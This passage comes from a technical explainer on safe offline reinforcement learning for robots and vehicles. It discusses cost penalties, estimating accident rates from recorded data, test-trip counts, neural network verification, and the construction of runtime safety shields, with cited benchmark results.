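| Fourth | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Highest | 0.39 | 0.00 |

This is good evidence that a heavier penalty can make an offline policy much safer. The dataset comes from DSRL, where unsafe behaviour is common, so the penalty applied to many recorded events. The heavier penalty also reduced the reward by nearly half. Raising the weight from the fourth value to the highest lowered the reward further with no measurable gain in safety.

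The penalty weight needed also depends on the task. When Chemingui and colleagues capped the weights available to O3SRL at 2, its average cost exceeded the limit on five of the eight tasks and was 13 times the limit for the circling drone. With a cap of 5, it stayed within the limit on all eight. They point out that choosing a good fixed weight normally requires trial runs, which offline training is supposed to avoid.

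Two other results on recorded data are harder to interpret. *OSIL* (2026), which presents a method for safe imitation learning, compares penalty coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.1 on one task. Adjusting the coefficient during training consistently gave lower costs than keeping it fixed, although the results were sensitive to the coefficient's value. *From Imitation to Optimization* (2025) reports a collision rate of 4.1 per cent for a driving policy trained with CQL and a safety penalty weight of −5, against 31.1 per cent for the best imitation policy. The penalised policy still collided in about one run in 24, and because the training method changed along with the penalty, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty.

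### Estimating the accident rate from old data

All these tests involved running the policy. A designer who has only the recorded data can instead try to estimate the new policy's accident rate by reweighting the old trips. A trip gets a larger weight if the new policy $\pi$ is more likely than the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ to act as the record shows:

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

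The estimated accident rate is the sum of the weights of all trips with an accident, divided by the total number of recorded trips.

Suppose the short route leads to a fall on 1 per cent of trips. The operator chose routes at random, took the short one on 200 of 1,000 recorded trips and fell on two of those 200. The new policy always takes the short route, so each short trip has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each long trip a weight of 0. The estimated fall rate is 5 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.01, which is correct. With one recorded fall, the estimate would be 0.005. With no recorded falls, which would happen 13.4 per cent of the time, it would be 0, because reweighting can only multiply accidents that are in the record.

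The typical relative error in the estimated risk is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the expected number of recorded accidents. An error of 10 per cent therefore takes about a hundred accidents, which means 10,000 trips by the short route if the risk is 0.01 per trip, and a million if it is 0.0001.

The estimate is less reliable when trips involve many decisions. Suppose each trip has 100 decisions, the new policy makes one definite choice at each, and the behaviour policy makes the same choice 90 per cent of the time. About one recorded trip in 37,600 will match the new policy from beginning to end. With 10,000 recorded trips, there is a 77 per cent chance that none matches, in which case the estimated accident rate is 0 however dangerous the new policy is. If one trip matches and ends in a fall, the estimate is an impossible 3.8 falls per trip.

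The formula also needs the behaviour policy's probabilities, which nobody knows exactly for a human driver. If the designer's estimates are off by 1 per cent in the same direction at every decision, the weight is wrong by a factor of 2.7 after 100 decisions.

An alternative is to train a network to predict the new policy's total cost. This avoids multiplying the ratios, but the predictions can have all the errors of other learned values. Chemingui and colleagues say that estimating a policy's performance from another policy's data is highly unstable, and they designed O3SRL to work without it.

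Reweighting is still useful for frequent events and short sequences of decisions, and might estimate well how often the robot will stumble. A high estimated accident rate based on many recorded accidents is also a good reason to reject a policy. An estimate of zero is a reason to accept a policy only if the record contains many trips that closely match what the policy would do.

### How many accident-free trips are enough

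If the robot falls with probability $p$ on each trip, the chance that it completes $N$ independent trips without a fall is $(1-p)^N$. After a clean record, a tester can rule out with 95 per cent confidence any value of $p$ that would make such a record less than 5 per cent likely. The highest remaining value satisfies $(1-p)^N = 0.05$, so

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

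| Trips without a fall | Highest fall rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% |

*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests each trained policy for 20 episodes, which is common on DSRL. A policy that causes an unsafe event in one of every seven or eight runs can still complete 20 episodes without one. The drone policies with an average cost of 0.00 came from three training runs and were each tested for 20 episodes. Even if all 60 episodes were free of accidents, the average accident rate of the three policies could be nearly 5 per cent.

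Showing that the robot falls less than once in 10,000 trips takes about 30,000 trips without a fall. At ten minutes per trip, this is 5,000 hours, or almost seven months of continuous driving. If the robot falls once during the test, the tester needs about 47,000 trips in total, or about 63,000 if it falls twice. The tester has to fix the number of trips in advance, because extending a test until the result looks good would pass too many unsafe policies.

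Retraining the policy, even to correct a fault, restarts the count of trips. Choosing among many policies also weakens the result. If a designer tests twenty policies, each with a fall rate of $3/N$, on average one of them will complete $N$ trips without a fall.

Usually only a simulator can supply this many trips. A simulator running at 100 times real speed covers 5,000 hours of driving in 50 hours. The tester can also choose the conditions. If one trip in ten is rainy, 3,000 ordinary trips include only about 300 rainy ones, but a simulator can run 300 rainy trips directly. If none of them ends in a fall, the fall rate in simulated rain is below about 1 per cent, though dry trips need a separate test.

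Hao's experiment illustrates why the test conditions have to vary. With 3 cm pillars, the safe success rates with and without the proximity penalty differed by only 1.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. With 5.5 cm pillars, they differed by about 80 points.

Running more simulated trips does not correct errors in the simulator. If the simulator's wet ramps are less slippery than real ones, 30,000 accident-free trips put a tight upper limit on the simulated accident rate but leave the real rate unknown. A smaller number of supervised trips in the real environment can reveal large differences from the simulator, but can't confirm an accident rate of 1 in 10,000.

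### Verifying a network over a region of inputs

Formal verification covers every input in a region, such as every position within a metre of a ledge, whereas a test checks one situation at a time. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) explains the usual method. The designer specifies a set of inputs and an unwanted output, and a program called a verifier searches the set for an input that produces this output. It returns "SAT" if such an input exists and "UNSAT" if none does, so the designer wants UNSAT.

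A very small network is enough to demonstrate the idea. Its input is the distance $d$ to a ledge in metres, and the robot drives forward if the output

$$f(d) = -0.1 + 3\max(0,\, d - 0.55) - 6\max(0,\, d - 0.62)$$

is above 0. The designer wants the robot to stop at every distance from 0 to 1 metre. Tests at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 metre find no fault, because the output is negative each time. But the network is a straight line between the points where a "max" term switches on, so a verifier only has to check the output at 0, 0.55, 0.62 and 1 metre. At 0.62 the output is 0.11. The robot would drive towards the ledge from anywhere between about 58 and 66 centimetres.

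Each unit of this kind is either on or off, so a network with $n$ of them can have up to $2^n$ combinations of on and off states, or about $10^{30}$ for 100 units. Verifiers can rule out many combinations without checking each one, but the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large network.

Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 agents to reach a target in a two-dimensional world with obstacles. The agents differed only in their random seed. The five best succeeded about 95 per cent of the time, and none of them collided in 100 random trials. But the verifier found unsafe inputs for all five, and none of the hundreds of agents the team analysed was safe for every input.

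Another measurement, also without a shield, gave collision rates of 0.21 to 0.62 per cent for the same five agents. This is consistent with the earlier trials, since 100 trials without a collision only rule out rates above 3 per cent. If the rates are per trial, all five agents would each complete 100 trials without a collision about 16 per cent of the time.

Verification can also show where a policy is safe. Corsi and colleagues first used a sampling program to divide the inputs into regions that looked safe or unsafe, which took four to eight minutes per policy. A verifier then checked the regions that looked safe, which took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy on a cluster with 160 processors. For a second task, in which a robot navigated without a map, they skipped the verifier to save time, so they had only a statistical assurance from the sampling.

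An UNSAT result covers only the property the designer wrote down. For example, "Do not turn left when there is an obstacle on the left" rules out one kind of collision, but it doesn't stop a car from driving too fast to brake, because there may be nothing beside the car at that moment. To prevent this, the designer needs a property that keeps the car in the viable set, and writing one requires a model of how the car moves. The proof also assumes the network's input is correct, so it gives no protection against a faulty sensor. A SAT result proves that an unsafe input exists, but not how often, if ever, the policy will meet it.

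### Signs that a well-paid policy is unsafe

The average return can look good while any of these problems is present. Several other measurements can reveal them:

- The success rate includes runs with accidents. Hao's arm could reach its target through a pillar, so its success rate stayed near 100 per cent even for policies that collided in 80 per cent of runs.
- The policy earns more than any policy known to be safe. In the drone sweep, the two lightest weights produced rewards of 0.86 and 0.90, while no policy within the cost limit earned more than 0.49. A reward that high probably depends on breaking the limit.
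- Most runs are equally good and a few are terrible. The robot on the short route earns 10 on 99 trips in 100, so its median return is 10 at any penalty. The designer should look at the worst runs individually.
- Retraining with another random seed changes the safety record. With a collision penalty of 10, two of Hao's ten policies had a safe success rate of at least 50 per cent with the thickest pillars, and the other eight did not.
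- A modest change in the penalty transforms the behaviour. *Constrained Policy Optimization* compared fixed penalties in trial-and-error training on a simulated walking task. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) reports massive costs with a coefficient of 1, while a coefficient of 5 led to policies that never learned to earn any reward.
- The policy regularly passes very close to a hazard. A clearance of 9.6 mm was enough for most runs with 3 cm pillars, but an error of a centimetre in the size of the pillar used it up.
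- Runs end sooner than the task requires. In preliminary experiments, Hao ended each run at the first collision, and the collision rate without the charge for closeness rose to 100 per cent during training. Every step cost the arm something, so a collision also put an end to its losses.
- The policy often chooses actions that are rare in the dataset, and the network predicts little danger from them. The low prediction may only reflect missing data. Simulated or supervised runs that start in those situations can check it.

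## Building a runtime shield

Corsi and colleagues analysed hundreds of agents and found none that was safe for every input. A designer who cannot train a fully safe policy can still use a shield to block unsafe actions at run time.

A penalty needs only a label for each unsafe event, which the designer can add afterward. A shield has to check each action before the robot takes it, so it needs a definition of the unsafe states and some model of where each action leads.

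The model has to predict more than one step ahead. On the wet ramp, the robot slides for three steps before it falls, so a shield that blocks only the actions leading directly to a fall acts too late. The shield has to keep the robot off the ramp, which requires the viable set or an approximation of it. This calculation does not use rewards, so the designer does not have to decide how large the penalty for a fall should be.

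The model can come from equations or a simulator, from counts of recorded transitions, or from neural networks trained on those transitions.

### Deleting cells from a known model

Suppose a robot drives towards a ledge. Its state is its distance from the ledge in cells and its speed, from 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step it can lower its speed by one, keep it or raise it by one, and it then moves at its new speed. It falls if it moves more cells than remain before the ledge.

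The designer starts with every combination of distance and speed and repeatedly deletes those in which no action is safe. The first round deletes speed 2 at distance 0 and speed 3 at distances 0 and 1, because the robot goes over the ledge even if it brakes. The second round deletes speed 3 at distance 2, because braking there leads to speed 2 at distance 0, which the first round deleted. The third round deletes nothing, so the remaining combinations are the viable set.

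The shield is a table that lists, for each remaining combination, the actions that lead to another remaining combination. At distance 3 and speed 2, the robot may brake or keep its speed. Speeding up would take it to the ledge at speed 3, so the shield blocks that action.

Brorholt and colleagues use this procedure for systems whose states vary continuously. They divide the state space into small cells of equal size and define the safe cells as the largest set $S$ that satisfies

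$$S = \{c : c \text{ contains no unsafe state}\} \cap \{c : \text{some action leads from } c \text{ only to cells in } S\}.$$

They treat this as a two-player game. The first player chooses an action, and the second chooses any cell that the action could lead to. If the first player can stay in safe cells whatever the second does, the real system will stay safe too, because the second player can choose any outcome that chance could produce. Their theorem requires a complete list of the cells each action can reach. It also covers only the states at decision times, so the designer has to choose a short enough interval between decisions.

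For the bouncing ball, the state is the ball's height and velocity, and the agent decides every 0.1 seconds whether to hit. A hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. The ball counts as dead if it is within a centimetre of the ground and moving at no more than 1 metre per second. In most cells, either both actions are safe or neither is. The shield forces a hit only in a small region between these two groups.

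The hard part is finding which cells an action can reach, since each cell contains infinitely many starting points. Brorholt and colleagues place a regular grid of points in each cell, simulate 0.1 seconds from each point and record where the ball ends up. To account for the random loss of speed at a bounce, they can simulate the largest possible loss. With 16 points per cell, two actions and 3.6 million cells, this takes about 115 million simulations.

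Sampling can miss a cell that the ball could reach from a point between the samples, and the shield may then permit a dangerous action. The alternative is symbolic reachability analysis, which calculates a region guaranteed to contain every possible outcome. This region can also include outcomes that never happen, which makes the shield too strict rather than too lenient. Brorholt and colleagues compared the two approaches on the ball, using the program JuliaReach for the symbolic analysis.

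| Method | Cell width | Setting | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.02 | 4 points per cell | 1 min 50 s | The ball died in a test |
| Sampling | 0.02 | 16 points per cell | 2 min 14 s | No violation in tests |
| Sampling | 0.01 | 16 points per cell | 19 min | No violation in tests |
| Symbolic | 0.01 | Time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | No shield, starting state judged unsafe |
| Symbolic | 0.01 | Time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | Safe by construction |

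The evidence for the 19-minute shield is only statistical. The team tested the shield for a million episodes with an agent that chose actions at random, because a trained agent might avoid danger by itself and test the shield less. A million episodes without a violation put the violation rate below about five in a million, with 99 per cent confidence. The paper reports a limit of one in a million for the ball and five in a million for the other systems.

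The 41-hour shield needs no such test because it has a proof, but the proof applies only to the model, in which the ball loses at most 15 per cent of its speed at each bounce. If a real ball sometimes loses 20 per cent, neither shield has a guarantee.

The number of cells limits both approaches. Halving the cell width quadruples the number of cells for the ball, which has two state variables, and would multiply it by about a thousand for a system with ten. The slowest sampled shield, for the oil pump, took 5 hours and 23 minutes to build.

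The game also leaves out how likely each outcome is. In the route example, it rules out the short route whether the robot falls on one trip in a hundred or one in a million. A penalty would have to rise from 190 in the first case to almost two million in the second to do the same. But if the long route also has any chance of a fall, the game rules out both routes and no shield exists. A designer who has to accept some risk therefore needs a model with probabilities.

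### Estimating risk from recorded transitions

Galesloot and colleagues build a shield from a fixed dataset. The designer specifies which states are unsafe, which are targets and which transitions are possible. The method estimates only the probabilities of those transitions.

The first step counts how often each action in each state led to each next state. An estimate based on a few transitions could be far off, so the method puts an interval around it. For an action recorded $N$ times, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives a margin of

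$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}}$$

on either side of the estimate. The true probability lies outside this interval with a probability of at most $\delta_T$.

The more intervals a model has, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. Galesloot and colleagues therefore choose a permitted probability of error for the whole model, 0.1 in their experiments, and divide it equally among the transitions. With 800 possible transitions, each interval has a permitted probability of error of only 0.000125, which widens the margin at 200 recorded transitions from 0.087 to 0.156.

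The second step calculates the worst-case chance of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state. This chance is 1 in a target state and 0 in an unsafe one. For any other state $s$ and action $a$, the method uses

$$Q(s,a) = \min_{T} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a).$$

Here $T$ ranges over all probabilities that fit the intervals and add up to 1. Suppose an action leads to a slippery path with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and otherwise to a dry one. The robot reaches its target with probability 0.5 from the slippery path and 1 from the dry one. Its worst-case probability of reaching the target is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.85.

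The last step is to compare this number with a risk limit $\theta$. The shield permits an action if its worst-case chance is above $1 - \theta$, so it would permit this one at a limit of 0.2 and block it at 0.1. Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with at least 90 per cent probability at their settings, every permitted action is also within the risk limit in the real environment. The proof assumes that every state has at least one permitted action. If no action in a state meets the limit, their program permits the one that comes closest and any that are nearly as good, so the limit no longer holds in that state. They apply the shield during training, but a robot could also check the same table before each action.

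The limit applies to each decision, not to the whole trip. The method evaluates each action as if the robot will choose the safest actions afterwards, and it does not count the risks the robot has already taken. Suppose a robot passes ten junctions, each with a shortcut on which it falls 4 per cent of the time and a detour that is always safe. With a limit of 0.05 and plenty of data, the shield permits every shortcut, because one shortcut followed only by detours has a risk of 0.04. A robot that takes all ten shortcuts falls on about 34 per cent of trips.

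### The two routes with intervals

Suppose the robot has made 200 trips by the short route without a fall, and the designer wants a 90 per cent interval for the fall probability. The estimate is 0 and the Hoeffding margin is 0.087, so the worst case is a fall on 8.7 per cent of trips. A shield with a risk limit of 0.05 blocks the route until the record contains about 600 fall-free trips.

Estimating the long route's risk requires no data, because the designer has declared that no transition leads from it to a fall. Its risk is therefore exactly 0, and the shield permits it at any limit.

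Hoeffding's inequality needs many trips to give a narrow interval here, because its margin shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trips. An exact binomial interval is tighter. If an outcome never occurs in $N$ trips, the upper limit of a two-sided 90 per cent interval is $1 - 0.05^{1/N}$, because the interval leaves 5 per cent at each end. This is the same formula as for accident-free test trips.

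| Fall-free trips | Highest risk, Hoeffding | Highest risk, exact binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 15.9% | 5.0% |
| 200 | 8.7% | 1.5% |
| 600 | 5.0% | 0.50% |
| 3,000 | 2.2% | 0.10% |
| 1,500,000 | 0.10% | 0.0002% |

With the exact interval, 59 fall-free trips are enough for a limit of 0.05. For a limit of 0.001, the exact interval needs about 3,000 trips and Hoeffding's inequality about 1.5 million. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that other methods may give tighter intervals and say they chose Hoeffding's inequality for its simplicity.

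The actual method is stricter than this example. It divides the permitted error among all the transitions and starts its estimates from a prior, which acts like a few imaginary observations of every possible outcome. With the prior used in two of the four benchmarks, the estimated fall risk after 200 fall-free trips would be about 1.9 per cent instead of 0.

If the data contains 200 trips on the short route and no falls, a learner takes that route however large the penalty for falling is. A shield that limits the risk of a fall to 0.01 blocks the route, because 200 trips are too few to rule out a higher risk. The shield blocks more routes when data is missing.

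The rainy trips show the same difference. If the model treats rain and dry weather as different states, it has only two rainy trips by the short route. With no falls in two trips, the upper limit on the chance of a fall is 78 per cent, so the shield blocks the short route in the rain. If the model leaves out the weather, it counts 200 trips together, which hides how few were in the rain.

This caution depends on the designer's list of possible transitions. If a fall is possible on the long route and the designer left it out, the shield permits that route without any evidence. If the designer instead lists a fall as possible everywhere, the shield blocks both routes until there is enough data on one of them.

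A more detailed model can weaken the result. Suppose the designer divides the short route into ten steps, with a possible fall at each. After the same 200 fall-free trips, the exact upper limit is still 1.5 per cent for each step, but the worst case for the whole route is now $1 - 0.985^{10}$, or about 14 per cent. This calculation assumes that every step is as dangerous as its own interval permits, although such a route would almost certainly have produced a fall in 200 trips. Long tasks therefore need much more data, or a model with fewer steps.

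The method also needs a separate count for every state-action pair. The largest benchmark, a simplified Pacman game, had 118,000 states. Dividing the ball's state space into cells of width 0.02 gives 900,000 cells, and recording each action just 59 times in each cell would take about 106 million transitions.

### Learning the viable set with neural networks

A neural network can estimate the safety of states similar to recorded ones, so it does not need a count for each cell. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents MoViL, a method that replaces the table of cells with a series of networks.

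MoViL begins with the set $K_0$ of all states that are not themselves unsafe. Each round keeps only the states from which some action is certain to lead to a state kept by the previous round:

$$K_{k+1} = K_k \cap \{s : \text{some action leads from } s \text{ into } K_k \text{ with probability 1}\}.$$

After $k$ rounds, the set contains the states from which the robot can stay safe for at least $k$ steps. Wang and Zhang prove that, under mild conditions, the sets shrink towards the exact viable set.

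With recorded data, each round labels every transition 1 if it caused no violation and its next state was kept in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. A network then learns to predict the label from the starting state. On the wet ramp, the first round removes the last sliding state, because every recorded transition from it ends in a fall. The second and third rounds remove the other two sliding states. The state before the ramp stays as long as enough recorded trips went around the ramp.

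The labels are 0 or 1 in every round, so the danger signal does not fade with distance as it does with a discounted penalty or FISOR's estimate of danger. MoViL can still miss a danger if it stops too early, since $k$ rounds cover only $k$ steps ahead. Its benchmark versions ran for 20 to 100 rounds and stopped when the share of states passing the test had stabilized.

One safe action is enough to make a state viable, even if most recorded actions there were dangerous. MoViL therefore gives positive labels much more weight in training. It corrects the network's output for this weighting and keeps a state if the estimated share of positive labels is at least 0.1. It also keeps any recorded state whose run continued without a violation for as many steps as there have been rounds, because wrongly deleting one state can lead later rounds to delete the states before it.

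To judge actions, MoViL trains two more networks to predict the label from the state and the action. At run time, the shield lets the policy's action through if the lower of the two predictions is at least 0.99. Otherwise it compares ten candidates, the original action and nine random variations of it, and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. That action does not have to pass the 0.99 test, so the shield can replace an action that fails the test with another that fails, or keep the original.

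A second theorem shows that the learned sets contain no doomed states and keep every state in which the recorded behaviour was likely enough to stay safe. The theorem assumes a deterministic environment and a limit on the networks' errors in every round, but it does not show that a trained network meets that limit.

Random environments cause problems for both tests. If the robot slips off an icy bridge nine times in ten whatever it does, a tenth of the labels can be positive and the state may count as viable. An action with a 1 per cent risk of a fall has a true score of 0.99, exactly at the threshold for actions. A tiny error in the network could therefore determine whether the short route passes or fails.

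### How accurate MoViL was

Wang and Zhang first tested MoViL on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer, with a round obstacle in its way. They trained it on 200,000 transitions with random steering. For comparison, they used a separate numerical calculation on a fine grid to find the correct viable set.

| Method | Overlap with the correct set | Doomed states classed as safe | Viable states classed as unsafe | Training time |
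|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.3% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FISOR | 94.5% | 0.00% | 5.5% | 84 s |
| FVI, with known equations | 99.1% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |

MoViL has the best overlap, which is the number of states in both sets divided by the number in at least one. However, FISOR never classed a doomed state as safe in this test, and for a shield that error is worse than the reverse. A designer could therefore prefer FISOR's set, even though it rules out more of the available space.

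Another experiment compared MoViL with six offline methods on 17 tasks from the DSRL benchmark. The cost limit was 10 on every task, and each result is an average over three training runs with 20 episodes each. One of the six, GSCO, limits how far the learned policy can move away from the recorded behaviour.

| Method | Tasks within the limit | Mean reward, 8 robot tasks | Mean cost, 8 robot tasks | Mean reward, 9 driving tasks | Mean cost, 9 driving tasks |
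|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 2 | 0.57 | 1.71 | 0.64 | 4.37 |
| CPQ | 13 | 0.33 | 3.10 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| CDT | 6 | 0.73 | 1.41 | 0.44 | 1.18 |
| LSPC | 9 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.09 |
| FISOR | 16 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| GSCO | 17 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| MoViL | 17 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.03 |

The costs are multiples of the limit, so MoViL's averages correspond to 0.4 units of cost per episode on the robot tasks and 0.3 on the driving tasks. Both are far below the limit but above the method's target of zero.

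The policy under the shield accounts for part of the result. It imitates the highest-reward fifth of the trajectories whose cost was at most 10. On the robot tasks, this policy alone got a higher reward than the shielded version, but its cost was close to the limit. Always taking the candidate with the lowest predicted cost, without the 0.99 test, gave a lower reward and a higher cost than the full method, so the learned viability test adds something beyond the cost estimate.

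MoViL also worked about as well on three tasks when the viability networks had only a quarter of the data. But the DSRL data contains many violations, and MoViL's shield, like a penalty, depends on them. If a dataset contains none, every label is 1 in every round and the shield has no basis for rejecting any action.

### Barrier functions trained on labelled states

Control engineers often build a shield from a barrier function, which gives each state a number $B$ that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The shield limits how fast this number may fall:

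$$\frac{dB}{dt} + \kappa(B) \ge 0,$$

where $\kappa$ is an increasing function with $\kappa(0) = 0$. If $B$ is a robot's distance from a ledge in metres and $\kappa(B) = B$, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second from 2 metres away and at half a metre per second from half a metre away. If the policy proposes 1.5 metres per second at the closer distance, the shield reduces it to 0.5. In general, the shield looks for the permitted action closest to the one proposed, which is a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program.

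Distance works as a barrier only if the robot can change its speed instantly. If a robot needs a metre to stop and is half a metre from the ledge, it may have no action that satisfies the condition. A valid barrier for this robot must also account for speed, and finding one by hand is hard for systems with many variables.

Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, train a network to be the barrier. Their dataset has safe and unsafe trajectories, with a label for each state. They train a second network to predict how actions change the state.

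The training loss has six terms. Two make $B$ positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones. Two others train $B$ so that recorded transitions into safe states satisfy the limit on how fast $B$ may fall, and transitions into unsafe states violate it. A fifth discourages large jumps in $B$ between successive states.

The sixth, conservative term is based on CQL. From each safe state, the program samples random actions, predicts where they would lead and lowers $B$ there, most strongly where $B$ is highest. The other terms keep $B$ positive at recorded safe states, so the reduction mainly affects states outside the data. The shield therefore steers the robot away from unfamiliar states as well as unsafe ones, much as pessimism does in training.

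On a simple navigation task, a policy trained by behaviour cloning collided in 21.8 per cent of runs without a shield and in none of 500 runs with the conservative barrier. Its success rate hardly changed. An ordinary neural barrier, trained without the sixth term, also prevented all collisions. In tests where the shield used images of the scene, the policy collided in 36 per cent of runs without a shield, 6 per cent with the ordinary barrier and none with the conservative one. But the image tests had only 50 runs, and a different controller still collided in 4 per cent of runs with the conservative barrier.

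A badly trained shield can make a policy less safe. Tabbara and Sibai tested three learned shields on five policies for a swimming robot with a speed limit. The average cost was 1.49 times the limit without a shield. It fell to 0.59 with the conservative barrier, but rose to 2.34 with the ordinary one and 5.1 with iDBF, a barrier designed to keep the system close to recorded states. The cost may have risen because the shield's corrections take the robot into states outside the data, where the barrier's estimates are wrong.

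For a hopping robot, the conservative barrier reduced the average cost from 0.74 to 0.31. Even with the barrier, BCQ-Lag's policies exceeded the limit on both tasks. FISOR had a very low cost on both tasks without a separate shield, but it earned almost no reward. Tabbara and Sibai acknowledge that their method has no formal guarantee.

The labels are another weakness. If the designer labels only collisions as unsafe, a car that is too close to stop in time still counts as safe, and training makes $B$ positive in that state. The transition terms can lower $B$ shortly before a collision, but nothing in the loss extends this effect back over the whole braking distance.

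### Passing danger back through a barrier

Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, address this weakness by learning the barrier with a recursion. The designer supplies a safety margin $\ell(s)$, such as the distance to an obstacle, which is negative in unsafe states. The value of a state is the smaller of its own margin and the best value the robot can reach next:

$$B(s_t) = \min\{\ell(s_t),\ \max_a B(s_{t+1})\}.$$

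Suppose a car is 3 metres from an obstacle. On one recorded run, its margin falls to 1 metre and then to −0.2 metres. On another run from the same state, it turns away and its smallest margin is 1.5 metres. The starting state has a value of 1.5 because the car can turn away. If only the first run were possible, the value would be −0.2.

The recursion alone is not enough, because a network could satisfy it by giving every state the same low value. The training target therefore adds a discount:

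$$(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\{\ell(s),\, B(s')\}.$$

This target uses only the recorded next state $s'$, so the program never estimates the result of an unrecorded action. To approximate the maximum, the program penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates, which moves the estimate towards the better recorded outcomes.

V-OCBF learns the barrier without a model of the environment, but it needs one at run time to calculate how each action would change $B$. It trains this model separately on the recorded transitions. If the robot's physical limits leave no action that satisfies the barrier condition, the program permits a violation and penalizes it in proportion to the square of its size. The shield no longer enforces its condition in such a state, though Tayal and colleagues report that their tests rarely needed this exception.

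They tested the method on a vehicle that had to avoid an obstacle. The dataset came from 1,500 runs with random steering. For each method, they counted the episodes without a collision, using 500 episodes and five random seeds.

| Method | Episodes without a collision |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 48.9% |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | 65.1% |
| COptiDICE | 68.9% |
| Behaviour cloning with an ordinary neural barrier | 92.5% |
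| Behaviour cloning with iDBF | 92.9% |
| Behaviour cloning with the conservative barrier | 93.6% |
| FISOR | 95.8% |
| Behaviour cloning with V-OCBF | 98.3% |

All four barriers cut a policy's collision rate from about half of its runs to less than 8 per cent. BEAR-Lagrangian, which adjusts the weight on cost during training, still collided in more than a third. This is some of the clearest evidence that a shield can prevent collisions that training with a weighted cost did not. But the comparison covered only one task with random training data, so it is weak evidence about other tasks, and V-OCBF's developers ran it themselves.

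With V-OCBF, the vehicle still collided in about one run in 58. When the shield used the true equations of motion instead of the learned model, 99.5 per cent of episodes were safe, so most of the remaining collisions seem to come from errors in the learned model. Training the barrier on the learned model's predictions reduced the share of safe episodes to 94.6 per cent, which supports training it only on recorded transitions.

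Tayal and colleagues tested their method on five simulated walking and swimming robots with speed limits, and report fewer violations than with any of the other methods. They prove that a system with an exact barrier and exact equations stays in the safe region for one more step. They note that errors in either network can break this guarantee and that the learned barrier is not a verified certificate.

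### Choosing a construction

| | Safety game | Interval model | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer supplies | Unsafe states and a model or simulator | Unsafe and target states, possible transitions, a dataset and a risk limit | A dataset with safety labels or a safety margin |
| Recorded accidents | Not needed | Not needed if the possible transitions are listed | Usually needed |
| Size in these studies | Up to 7 million cells | Up to 118,000 states | Walking robots and camera images |
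| Guarantee | Every run of the model with symbolic analysis, a measured rate with sampling | A risk limit for each decision, with a stated confidence | None for the trained networks |
| Typical failure | The model is wrong | The list of transitions is incomplete, or sparse data blocks too much | The network is wrong in unfamiliar states |

For a designer with an accident-free dataset, the row on recorded accidents matters most. The game and the interval model can block an action that has never led to an accident, because the designer has specified that an accident is possible. MoViL has to learn this from recorded violations. V-OCBF can learn a little from accident-free data, since the safety margin shrinks as the vehicle approaches an obstacle. But if the recorded vehicle never hits anything, none of the training targets is negative. The conservative barrier can lower its values outside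 the data, which helps only if the robot would have to leave the data to cause an accident.

The shield's model needs only the variables that affect safety, so the limit on size is less severe than it looks. A delivery robot's policy may take camera images, a map and a battery reading as inputs, while a shield that keeps the robot from driving off ledges may need only its speed and its distance from the edge. With a hundred values each, these two variables give 10,000 cells, and a safety game of that size is easy to solve. The robot needs reliable sensors for both variables, and the model has to use the braking distance on the worst surface the robot may encounter.

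Other hazards cannot be reduced in this way. The hopping robot's state has 11 variables, and splitting each into ten values would give 100 billion cells. Whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian depends partly on what the pedestrian does next. A game that lets the pedestrian move in any direction at any moment may leave the car with no safe action except standing still. The designer then has to limit what the pedestrian can do in the model, estimate the probabilities of the pedestrian's movements from data, or use a learned shield that carries no guarantee.

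## Joining the shield to the offline-trained network

A finished shield gives a set of permitted actions, $A_{\text{sh}}(s)$, for every state $s$. A post-shield applies this set only at run time, while a pre-shield also applies it during offline training. Both block the same actions at run time, so they are equally safe if the shield is correct. They differ in how much reward the robot earns and in what the network does if the shield fails.

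### The two procedures

A post-shield works with any trained network:

1. Train the network on the dataset, with or without a penalty.
2. At run time, observe the state $s$ and let the network propose an action $a$.
3. If $a$ is in $A_{\text{sh}}(s)$, carry it out.
4. If not, choose a substitute from $A_{\text{sh}}(s)$, carry that out and record an intervention.
5. If $A_{\text{sh}}(s)$ is empty, carry out an emergency action chosen in advance, such as braking.

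A pre-shield changes the training as well:

1. Compute the permitted actions for every state in the dataset and store them.
2. For each recorded transition, use the target
$$r + \gamma \max_{a' \in A_{\text{sh}}(s')} Q(s',a').$$
3. Restrict the policy to permitted actions. If the actions form a short list, set the probability of each blocked action to 0 and rescale the others so that they add up to 1.
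4. At run time, keep the same restriction in place.

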